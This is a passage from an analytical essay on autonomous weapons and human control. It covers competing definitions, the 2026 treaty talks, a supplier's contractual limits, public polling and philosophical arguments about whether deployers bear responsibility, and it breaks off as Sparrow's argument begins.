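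There is also a moral argument, which Amoroso and Tamburrini describe in terms of human dignity: a person selected by a machine cannot appeal to any humanity shared with the attacker. This applies to soldiers as well as civilians. The argument is most persuasive when a soldier is trying to surrender. It is weaker when the alternative is a shell fired from ten kilometres away, because the soldier would have little chance of appealing to anyone then either.

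Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to stop malfunctions from becoming attacks on protected people, to provide someone who can be held responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect life and property. They argue that control at the planning stage, an approach they associate with the Netherlands, often fails to achieve this. It can work for a warehouse that staff have studied for months, but it works badly for targets of opportunity. The state still owes civilians constant care after the weapon is on its way, but no one acting for the state can then influence what happens. Their example is the loitering munition, because conditions may change while it circles.

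However, their "if-then" rules allow for differences between attacks. By default, a person chooses the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions, but states could agree on exceptions. For deliberate targeting, a person might only need to confirm that nothing important has changed. A veto might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would always count in favour of stricter control.

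This is a sensible compromise, but "defensive" is not a safe category by itself. The Patriot battery that killed two British airmen in 2003 was defending itself. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, the surroundings would also count, including the presence of friendly forces, but whoever drafted the exception would have had to give enough weight to the many coalition aircraft flying nearby.

Horowitz and Scharre point out that people have fought without full knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone. Almost no weapon has ever met a standard of control that requires full knowledge and the ability to recall the weapon, so such a standard cannot show what is new about autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre regard a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range using only sensor data as clearly in control. They contrast the pilot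 with someone in a closed room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing anything about what it will hit.

They therefore propose three components of human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know of the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over it. The proposal doesn't require anyone to be able to abort the attack after launch, and it allows several people to share the decisions, with each responsible for their own part.

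The comparison with the catapult leaves out how long the commander is without information. Suppose a civilian lorry that the munition would mistake for an army truck passes the crossroads about once an hour, at random. If a shell lands 40 seconds after the last look at the road, the chance that such a lorry arrives in that time is about 1 per cent. For a munition that searches for ten minutes, the chance is 15 per cent, and for one that searches for an hour it is 63 per cent. The commander can't abort the attack in any of these cases, but her information is much less reliable when the munition searches for an hour.

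Horowitz and Scharre could accept this, since a commander who knew of those odds would hardly have enough information to ensure that the launch was lawful. Like Wood, who argues for control set in advance, they allow control to be exercised at the time of deployment, but their standard doesn't make every deployment acceptable. An hour's search may be reasonable over a desert road that only the army uses but indefensible beside a village. They therefore disagree with Amoroso and Tamburrini mainly about who makes this judgement. Horowitz and Scharre leave it largely to the commander, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the exceptions beforehand.

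### Command in place of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that armed forces should stop aiming for this kind of control. It draws on mission command, a practice with Prussian roots in which a commander sets the limits, the acceptable risk and the purpose, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. A machine would receive its orders in the same way and act on its own within the commander's intent.

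They have two practical reasons. An enemy can jam the link an operator would use to intervene, so a system that depends on intervention may fail when it is most needed. A force that waits for an operator also loses much of the speed it bought the machine for. Devitt (2023) proposed an earlier version of the idea, in which autonomous systems would have instructions modelled on those that patients write in advance about their medical care.

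Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional ground vehicle that has to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify her, with a recommendation, if a detour will add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, gets no connection, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it once the message gets through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

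In the story, this counts as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But a munition that followed trucks out of its permitted square kilometre because the commander's purpose was to stop ammunition would be showing the same initiative. If a limit protects villagers, the machine can't be allowed to relax it when it loses contact. Hepworth and colleagues call for firm guardrails and acknowledge that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. Still, the example shows how hard it would be to have both guardrails and initiative.

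They also define meaningful human control narrowly, requiring that an operator have direct oversight and be able to intervene. That fits the robot arms control committee's standard but not the view of Horowitz and Scharre, who accept weapons that nobody can recall. The looser accounts of control therefore already allow much of what "command" would permit. Command mainly adds the machine's freedom to interpret its orders.

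### What the official wordings demand

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre list measures in the 2012 version meant to ensure this, including realistic testing against an adversary that adapts, displays that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, and protection against tampering.

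These are substantial demands on the design of a weapon, but they do not require a person to choose each target. Hepworth and colleagues quote the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and the policy sets conditions for such weapons rather than prohibiting them. Defense One's statement that American policy requires people to select every target is therefore stronger than the wording of the directive, which allows "judgment" to be exercised before launch and sets no minimum for what is "appropriate".

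The UN expert group uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The parties disagree about whether "control" requires more than judgement alone, though it seems to, since the word suggests a continuing power over the weapon. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that references to control and judgement in the group's final report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

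The Red Cross makes the clearest demands. It still uses the phrase "meaningful human control", as the title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) shows, but it relies more on specific prohibitions. A working paper of August 2026, summarised in ICRC (2026), recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting all others to targeting objects that are military "by nature".

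That restriction is tighter than Article 52, in which nature is only one of four grounds. An army truck is military by nature. A hired civilian lorry full of shells or a petrol station that supplies an army is military only because of its use, so a person would have to decide to attack it. The restriction would still leave the dairy driver at risk if the munition mistook his lorry for an army truck, which is one reason the ICRC also wants to prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable.

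| Wording | What it asks of people | Would it allow the one-hour munition at the crossroads? |
|---|---|---|
| United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judgment over the use of force, at a level that depends on the case | Possibly, after testing and with limits on its use |
| UN expert group: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judgement and control that suit the circumstances | Disputed, because the parties disagree about when people must exercise them |
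| ICRC: "meaningful human control", with specific bans | Control, plus limits on what the weapon may attack | Perhaps against army trucks, if its effects are predictable enough; not against soldiers or a hired lorry |

Britain has discussed in 2026 whether to drop its rule that people always choose targets. How much this would change depends on what counts as choosing. Horowitz and Scharre list Britain among at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles, rockets or planes without a person pressing a button for each one. Such a system complies with the rule only if switching it on counts as choosing its targets.

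Dropping the rule could just bring policy into line with that practice, or it could also open the way to munitions that search for vehicles near villages. A replacement that distinguished the ship's gun from such munitions, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions do, would allow the gun and leave open whether to allow the munitions.

### The treaty talks of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. In 2019 they agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines, but they did not agree on what people must do as a result.

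From 2024 to 2026, the expert group's task was to draft elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. According to a UN transcript, its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements filled 22 paragraphs of the draft report. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) welcomed them as a fair reflection of where the parties had converged, but said several critical elements were missing.

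The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group's working draft from the previous December, prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and permits the weapons' use only in accordance with humanitarian law. It bars states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, though they may keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. Much of this restates duties that states already have. Only the clause on context-appropriate judgement and control could add to those duties, which is why its position and wording caused so much argument.

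A November 2024 draft listed a prohibition on using autonomous weapons without human control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair later moved the idea from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. That could strengthen it by making it a separate duty, but could also make it easier to reject, since a state that wants no new duties now has a reason to oppose it.

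Human Rights Watch calls the final report "significantly watered down". Another, more specific claim is that negotiators weakened a clause on human review of targets. This would be serious because a duty to review each target is much harder to reinterpret than a duty to exercise "appropriate" control. The shifts in the earlier drafts make the claim plausible but don't establish it, because they concern where the control requirement stood, not what happened to a review clause in the final session.

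The Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and agreed to two more years of work, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Anews reports that the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

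Some delegations at the UN talks refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* adds Israel and puts the number of states in favour at about 100 of the 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the week.

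Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions are fair, because the conference committed all the parties, including opponents of a treaty, to work on a text but not to be bound by it. The states that opposed binding rules include some with the most advanced weapons. A treaty made elsewhere could proceed without those states, but it would not bind them.

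### A supplier that sets its own limits

While governments argued over wording, Anthropic tried to set contractual limits on how its AI could be used, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) interprets the dispute as a sign of tension between civilian rules for AI and a state's claim to run its own security policy.

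The contract term barring the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons mattered because it was stricter than American policy, which allows for weapons that select their own targets under Directive 3000.09. A supplier has some grounds to insist on such a term, because it may know better than any commander where its software fails. A limit agreed in peacetime also doesn't depend on someone's judgement during a crisis.

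The government's case is also strong. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and an army can't easily plan an operation if a supplier may object to a lawful use of its product. If each supplier set its own terms, the rules of targeting would also depend on whose software a headquarters bought. These are good reasons for the state to make the rules itself, but weaker reasons to punish a supplier that declines to sell for one purpose, since the state can look for another supplier.

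The contractual limit on fully autonomous weapons would have covered only part of the problem. When Claude works inside Maven and an officer approves each target, the weapon is not fully autonomous, no matter how little time the officer has to decide. The limit did not require the officer to review targets carefully.

### What the public accepts

Jungherr and colleagues also surveyed public opinion. In January 2026, before the war with Iran, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from recommending safe evacuation routes to running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

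The last of these had the least support in every country. People also preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones everywhere, and among the lethal uses their support fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Still, opposition was milder than the campaign against "killer robots" might suggest. Average support for the autonomous system fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

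Views of AI in general predicted support better than views of autonomous weapons did. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits went with about 0.45 points more support for its military use, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17. Objecting on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to support for the six uses overall, though it clearly lowered support for the autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may expect rivals to build it anyway, but a single survey can't show that this is the reason.

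The survey results give governments little guidance on the dispute about timing. The question described a defensive system, which is the easiest kind to accept. The phrase "without human intervention" also left unclear whether a commander had first limited the system to, for example, one road for one hour. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

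## The argument that people always deploy and direct the machine

Nobody can call back some autonomous weapons after launch, but a person chose to launch them. Many defenders of these weapons think this settles who is responsible for what they do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every use of a targeting machine begins with a human decision to deploy it.
2. The deployer sets where, when and against what the machine acts.
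3. Whoever sets those terms, and knows or ought to know what they imply, answers for the result.
4. So some person is always responsible for how the machine is used.

If the argument is sound, somebody is already responsible before the weapon is launched, so responsibility depends much less on whether a person is in, on or off the loop.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases at least one person is "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deployment decisions and everything that follows from them. Writers who are less comfortable with the weapons also lend support to this view. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the claim that autonomous weapon systems (AWS) will be far more accurate than people, but also disputes that they must leave gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes. Schieman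 describes Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could justly be held responsible for a robot's war crime, but grants that there is still an "obvious sense" in which people bear responsibility for what lethal robots do.

Wood's "almost all" is weaker than the "always" in step 4, and the difference turns out to matter.

### Control that ends at launch

Wood (2026) defends the argument at length in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, starting from the claim that machines are not agents. They turn inputs into outputs, sometimes using probabilities, and he thinks it is mistaken to say they "decide" who dies. In his view, a person controls a weapon if its effects result from that person's choices, and if the person could foresee those effects and change them by choosing differently. A person can meet these conditions without watching the weapon after launch.

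Deployers exercise this control in two main ways, the first of which is to set operational constraints. Some come with the hardware, so a weapon with a single grenade can't bring down a tower block, and one with a five-mile range can't attack a city fifty miles away. Deployers choose others for each mission, such as the area, the hour and a timer that switches the weapon off. A good constraint rules out a class of mistakes by keeping the weapon away from things it can't recognise.

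The second is to set targeting parameters, which determine what the weapon will attack inside those limits. A deployer can require matching readings from several sensors, raise the confidence score needed for an attack, or load a list of markings that identify what the weapon must not strike. She can also switch off a sensor that would be useless that day. Wood gives the example of a vibration sensor on soft ground, which passing tanks barely shake.

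Wood uses the thermostat in his office as an analogy. He sets it to 72°F, and it heats and cools the room without consulting him, but the temperature is still his doing. He then imagines a model that senses how warm he feels. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting, and a cold room could make him ill. Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. He could have changed the setting that morning but forgot. In his view, the thermostat was still under his control, and he failed in his duty to his colleague. He uses the case to argue against the "tracking" condition, which requires a system to respond to people's moral reasons.

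His other comparison is a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. A grenade can't tell one person from another, and nobody can predict where each fragment will go, but the soldier knows what grenades do and chooses to use one there. Wood argues that people control what they set in motion, though they never fully control how it turns out. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air also controls the rifle, though in a criminally careless way.

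The comparisons with a thermostat and a grenade show that people can keep control despite some delay and some ignorance of detail, but not how much delay or ignorance is compatible with control. A thermostat adjusts one quantity by a rule its owner understands, and a grenade goes off within seconds, but an autonomous weapon may search for an hour among objects that nobody has listed.

Wood calls a system "will-extending" when a person uses it to carry out an aim they formed themselves and understands the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. His position is more demanding than the bare four-step argument because it requires this competence, not merely that a person launches the weapon.

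### A tank or a bulldozer

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A deployer who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland. She can also send it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out but enemy tanks still are.

Some invented numbers show how much this can achieve. The number of civilian machines that the weapon should be expected to attack is:

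civilian machines in the area × chance of finding each one × chance of taking it for a tank

Suppose the weapon searches one grid square for an hour and carries enough warheads for everything it finds. It finds half of the heavy vehicles there, and attacks 90 per cent of the tanks and 60 per cent of the civilian machines it finds. The square contains four tanks. By day, eight bulldozers and excavators are at work on a nearby building site. In open country at night, there is a 5 per cent chance that a single farm machine is out.

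| | By day, near a building site | At night, in open country |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian machines expected in the area | 8 | 0.05 |
| Expected attacks on civilian machines | 8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.015 |
| Expected attacks on tanks | 4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8 |

By day, more than half of the weapon's attacks would be on civilian machines. At night, it would attack one civilian machine in about 67 missions. The risk falls by a factor of 160, although the weapon is still just as bad at recognising a bulldozer. The reduction comes entirely from the deployer's decision, which strongly supports Wood's view that the important decisions come before launch.

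Improving the weapon would achieve less. If a camera cut the chance of mistaking a civilian machine for a tank from 60 to 10 per cent, the daytime figure would drop to 0.4, still about 27 times the night-time figure. Adding sensors doesn't always help. The radar, the microphone and the vibration sensor may all mistake a bulldozer for a tank because it is a big, loud, heavy metal vehicle. A camera measures something different, but an ordinary one is of little use in the dark.

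The deployer also has to estimate the "one chance in twenty". Suppose her staff watched the square for 20 nights and saw no farm machines. The true chance of one appearing on a given night could still be as high as about 15 per cent (three divided by 20, as with weapon trials), which would triple the risk to 0.045. If she ought to know what her terms imply, that includes how reliable this estimate is.

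Suppose a farmer takes his combine harvester out at eleven at night to bring in the last of the wheat before it rains. The weapon is already in the air. One civilian machine is now certain to be in the square, and the expected number of attacks on it is 0.3, twenty times the risk the deployer accepted. She can't call the weapon back, shrink the search area or send it information about the farmer. She also can't intervene if one of the tanks stops beside an occupied farmhouse.

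Wood accepts that this can happen. He points out that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight, though an hour's search leaves far more time for them to change.

### Why advice could be the greater threat

Wood thinks software that only gives advice can be worse for responsibility than a weapon that nobody can recall. Someone who launches such a weapon knows she cannot call it back, so she has to consider beforehand which targets it should attack, who else may be nearby and which limits to set. If she does this properly, the decision is plainly hers.

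An officer who uses a decision-support system is in a different position, because the machine's recommendation comes first and influences everything the officer thinks afterwards. The officer may also believe that the software has drawn on more information than any person could. Officers who defer to it still make choices of great moral weight, but Wood says that they have stopped acting as moral beings and become "cogs in a machine". He calls a system "will-offloading" when people use it in this way. A system can be will-offloading even if a person approves every strike and the software cannot harm anyone by itself.

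*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which people treat a machine's output as "moral insulation". Layers of computation, confidence scores and procedure then shield the person who decides.

Wood considers the objection that a senior intelligence officer who sets parameters for the software and tells analysts to act on its results is doing the same as someone who launches a weapon with set limits. Wood replies that the cases differ in kind, because the person who deploys a weapon makes a real decision in advance, while the user of advisory software becomes involved only after the software has produced a result.

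This answer compares the wrong people. The analysts come in late, but the senior officer doesn't. If she chose the parameters carefully, the software extends her will and the analysts help to carry it out, however little thinking they do. The same software can extend one person's will and take over another's. People who deploy weapons can also defer to machines. If a planning program reports that the grid square is free of farm vehicles, and the commander launches the anti-tank weapon without asking how the program reached that result, the weapon carries out a judgement that the commander never really made.

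The two terms therefore describe how a system is used better than what kind of system it is. Wood partly concedes this when he says that design and training affect whether advisory software improves a person's judgement or replaces it. The experiments on automation bias also support this, because Holbrook's volunteers deferred to a machine far more readily than the West Point cadets did.

An officer who defers to the software is still responsible, because she had a duty to judge the target and didn't. But she has no decision of her own that she could defend afterwards.

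### When nobody decided to deploy the whole thing

Premise 1 fits a munition that operates for an hour after a commander launches it, but it fits less well when a weapon stays switched on for months. Suppose a commander sets up an automatic gun in March to cover an empty valley. She moves to another post in June, and her successor takes over the gun, which is already running. In September, refugees begin to use the valley. Her decision to deploy the gun was reasonable in March, but nobody has made a new decision about deploying it since.

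Defenders can reply that leaving a weapon switched on is also a choice, and that the successor took over responsibility for the gun along with the command. This is right if he knew about the gun and had a duty to review it, but then his responsibility comes mostly from that duty rather than from the decision in March. An armed force could make premise 1 true of such weapons by having every deployment lapse after, say, 30 days unless a named officer renews it.

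Machines that direct other machines are a harder case. At the crossroads, one team wrote the depot rule and another connected the munitions to its list. People deployed each part, but it doesn't follow that anyone deployed the combination that killed the dairy driver. Bode notes that people and machines share the work of targeting in many places and through several networked systems, so such combinations are unlikely to be rare.

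A defender might reply that somebody must have connected the list to the munitions, and that this was a decision to deploy the whole system. That may be so, but the technician who made the connection may have thought she was sending positions to a map display. If premise 1 requires only some human decision in a machine's history, it is close to certain, because there nearly always is one. Premise 3 also requires a person who knew, or should have known, what the decision would lead to.

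### Terms that the deployer cannot read

Premise 2 is that the deployer sets what the machine acts against. Wood's anti-tank weapon makes this plausible. Its sensors measure size, noise and vibration, so a sensible officer can predict, without reading its code, that it will confuse tanks with bulldozers.

Operational constraints protect people well against the mistakes that a deployer knows about, but against others only by luck. Suppose that a program learned to recognise tanks from pictures, that most of the tanks in those pictures stood in churned mud, and that the program learned to treat the mud as part of the tank. A deployer who selects "tank" from a menu has no reason to keep the weapon away from muddy farmyards, because the word "tank" wouldn't make her think of them.

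Bad data could make such hidden faults common. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller quotes his critics Schwarz and Renic, who warn that incomplete, incorrect or contradictory data will produce "highly brittle systems". Heller expects machines to eventually fight more humanely than soldiers, but he calls his critics' points well taken.

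Wood replies that a deployer can constrain a program she doesn't understand. If the program may search only a small area that contains nothing but soldiers and military equipment, what it has learned matters less. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of an autonomous system clearing an enemy trench within a short period, and compares this to shelling the same trench. It also mentions assault dogs, which can be very reliable even though their handlers can't see how they think.

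This reply works for the trench, apart from soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It works less well the more a place contains. A deployer who has used a program for a fortnight doesn't know it the way a handler knows her dog after years of shared experience. *Reliability Standards* itself holds that a system can be called reliable only for a certain task, in a certain place and in the hands of a certain user. An anti-radiation missile usually flies towards the strongest radio source it finds, civilian or military. If somebody fires one where both are present and it hits the civilian source, the missile has behaved predictably and the user is at fault.

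Premise 2 also treats the deployer as one person, although several people usually set the limits on a weapon's use. An engineer chooses the default confidence score. Headquarters approves the weapon for a sector and warns in an annex against using it near heavy civilian machinery. A brigade planner picks grid square D-14, assuming the weapon will be used in darkness. A lieutenant who never saw the annex launches it at two in the afternoon instead of two in the morning because the truck carrying it arrived early. These people set every limit, but none of them chose the combination of place and time that puts the bulldozer drivers in danger.

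*Reliability Standards* notes that keeping even one autonomous weapon in the field takes at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, and that the work of each affects how the weapon behaves.

Wood's demand for competence helps his argument here. If the lieutenant doesn't know what the weapon confuses with tanks, the weapon isn't extending the lieutenant's will, and on Wood's account he shouldn't launch it. That seems right, but it turns the premise that deployers set the terms from a description of what happens into a requirement that armed forces may or may not meet. When they don't meet it, responsibility probably moves up to whoever let an untrained lieutenant have the weapon. To show this, an investigator would have to find out who that was and what they knew.

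### Harm that the deployer expected

Premise 3 is strongest when the deployer knows exactly what will go wrong. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) describes an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work inside with the military staff. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everybody in the building, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate.

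One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near a target, whereas the drone makes her a target. Wood answers that a drone can't attack anyone in the legal sense, because only agents attack. The person who deploys the drone has the same aim as the person who would have dropped the bomb, and fewer civilians die. Only the deployer could have broken the law, at the time of deployment, and Wood thinks the deployer did not.

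This argument is persuasive about who is responsible. The deployer knew that the drone would shoot people carrying mops and sent it in anyway, so she has to answer for those deaths. The argument is less persuasive about whether she did the right thing. Wood's own method suggests a third option, which is to attack after the cleaners and secretaries have gone home. If that was feasible, the comparison with the bomb does not excuse her.

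### Harm that nobody foresaw

Premise 3 covers only people who knew or ought to have known what their terms implied. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when a system directly causes harm that people did not foresee. If sometimes nobody is responsible, the word "always" must be removed from step 4.

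A deployer who didn't read the manual, or didn't look at a map that showed the building site, ought to have known and can't use ignorance as an excuse. But suppose the weapon has a fault that makes it attack the wrong object once in 5,000 engagements. If engineers run 1,000 honest and realistic trials, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the fault will not show up in any of them. The weapon then goes into service, a well-trained officer uses it with care, and it kills a family. It is hard to name anything that the officer or the engineers should have done differently.

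The law of war also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood relies on this rule when he argues that a pilot doesn't have to recognise wounded soldiers as an infantryman would. The same rule can protect a deployer who could not have learned about a hidden fault.

A common reply is that using a system one can't predict is itself culpable. A commander who launches a weapon near people, knowing it might do almost anything, is reckless whatever happens next. *A Moral Bind?* quotes a related idea, the "moral gambit". On this view, people who design or use an autonomous weapon know that it may do things they haven't predicted, and by going ahead they accept moral responsibility for those outcomes too.

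The reply works well for wildly unpredictable weapons, because someone can be at fault for taking such a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. It works less well for a weapon that fails once in 5,000 uses. The engineers knew that their trials might have missed some fault, but that is true of every weapon and every ambulance. If using a well-tested machine with a small unknown risk is culpable, almost every soldier is at fault. Otherwise, the reply gives no reason to blame anyone when the rare failure happens.

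Accepting responsibility in advance doesn't close this gap either. A person who has accepted it can owe the family an explanation, an apology and compensation, and can have a duty to withdraw the weapon until somebody finds the fault. But people can't become guilty just by agreeing to be. It also isn't clear that anyone has asked the officers who launch these weapons to accept this responsibility, or that they have ever done so.

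Wood argues that a deployer controls her weapon even though she can't control outcomes, because if control required controlling outcomes, people would control almost nothing they do. He also concludes that deployers remain the "authors of all outcomes" of the systems they use. These claims are consistent if an author is the person whose choice set things going, but not if being the author of an outcome means deserving blame for it.

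*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* takes the harder line that any accountability gap artificial intelligence creates comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and is not inherent in the technology. This explains many cases. The lieutenant who never saw the annex had an excuse, but the headquarters that let the warning get lost may not have one. A ministry that skips the trials can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what they would have found. But "any" is too strong, because the one-in-5,000 fault can get past an institution that did everything properly.

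### Good faith and fixed software

Wood assumes that the states, companies and soldiers involved act in good faith, meaning at least that they try to obey the law and make a reasonable effort to review their weapons. If they don't, he says, no rule will matter to them and discussing control is pointless.

Step 4 hardly needs the assumption of good faith. A commander who sends the anti-tank weapon to a building site because she doesn't care about the drivers is more to blame than one who sends it there through carelessness. Wood needs the assumption for his other conclusion, that armed forces can use such weapons permissibly.

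Much ordinary behaviour falls between good faith and bad. A staff may want to obey the law but be tired, short of people and under orders to destroy forty tanks by Friday. Its members will read "farmers are very unlikely to be out" more generously than in peacetime. Most rules exist for people like these. A superior can also avoid learning about a weapon's faults, or keep the lieutenant from learning about them, so that everyone can later say truthfully that they didn't know. Under premise 3 they ought to have known, but an investigator may find little written evidence to prove it.

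The second assumption is that the weapon does not learn while in use. Wood thinks that nobody should deploy weapons which do so, and he needs to exclude them, because a deployer's limits suit only the faults she knew about at launch. Someone who used a learning weapon might deserve blame for that choice, but she would no longer set what it acts against. (Wood's clever thermostat may use machine learning to get better at sensing how warm he feels. If it goes on doing so in his office, it is the kind of system that he would rule out as a weapon.)

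Software that stays fixed during each mission can cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a unit learns that its weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers, and plans its missions accordingly. The maker then installs a retrained version that handles bulldozers well but sometimes attacks grain silos. The software did not learn during use, so Wood's assumption holds, but the unit's knowledge of the weapon is out of date. For the deployer to stay competent in Wood's sense, someone has to tell her what each new version changes before she uses it.

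### What the deployer is responsible for

A published reply to Wood has the title *Responsibility for What?* (2024), and a good deal depends on how one answers that question.

Suppose that forty commanders each launch the anti-tank weapon once, at night, over open country. They have all trained on it, read the warnings and watched the ground beforehand. The expected number of attacks on civilian machines is 0.015 per mission, or 0.6 for all forty, and the chance that at least one farmer is attacked is about 45 per cent. Suppose also that one of these missions kills a farmer.

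If the commander who launched that weapon understood it and the terms were really hers, the four-step argument establishes that she can't blame the machine and has to explain why she used it there, what she knew about the farms and which limits she set. That conclusion is useful because it gives the farmer's family somebody to question and the commander a reason to check the ground properly next time.

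Whether she is to blame for the farmer's death is a separate question. She took the same care as the other 39 commanders and ran the same risk. The only difference is that the farmer was in her square, so if they did nothing wrong, it is hard to see what she did wrong. One can reasonably say that she should feel his death more heavily than they do and that her state owes his family compensation, but neither claim implies that she is to blame.

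The general who ordered all forty missions accepted close to an even chance that a farmer would come under attack, a risk that no single commander accepted. He should have to defend accepting it. Investigators who look only at the last launch will find a risk of 0.015 and may never ask him about the combined risk.

The argument also can't show that a deployment was wise. In the clearest case of responsibility discussed here, a commander knows that the weapon attacks bulldozers and launches it by day beside a building site. The commander makes the decision, sets the terms and knows what they imply, so all three premises and the conclusion hold, yet the deployment is still terrible. Wood says that he is not necessarily arguing for the use of such weapons, only that a lack of control need not rule them out.

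## Whether moral responsibility can be lost between people and machines

The argument from deployment shows that there is a person behind every launch, but not that this person deserves blame for every death that follows. Several philosophers think that some machines create a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for the harm but no one meets the conditions for blame.

### Machines that learn on the job

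*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a paper about machines in general, is the source of the term. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because people know what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. People don't have this common knowledge of complicated machines, but operators can learn from the manual how a machine will behave. They then control the machine and are responsible for what it does. Responsibility depends on control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

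Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that caused this. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that may not work. Lifts in a tower block might learn the building's traffic and still leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will do well on average, but it can't guarantee any one journey. He concludes that it would be unjust to blame people for what these machines do. He also thinks that society can't realistically give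 the machines up, so it has to find another way to deal with the responsibility gap.

He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer could still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The concession matters for weapons because people can control whether to release a learning machine even if they can't control what it learns. No fielded weapon is publicly known to learn during use. His argument does apply to present weapons that use neural networks, because even when the software is fixed, engineers have no list of what a network has learned. They can only infer it by testing, and they can miss a fault even when they look for it honestly.

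### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To fight justly, a force must be able to hold someone responsible, and justly so, for the deaths it causes.
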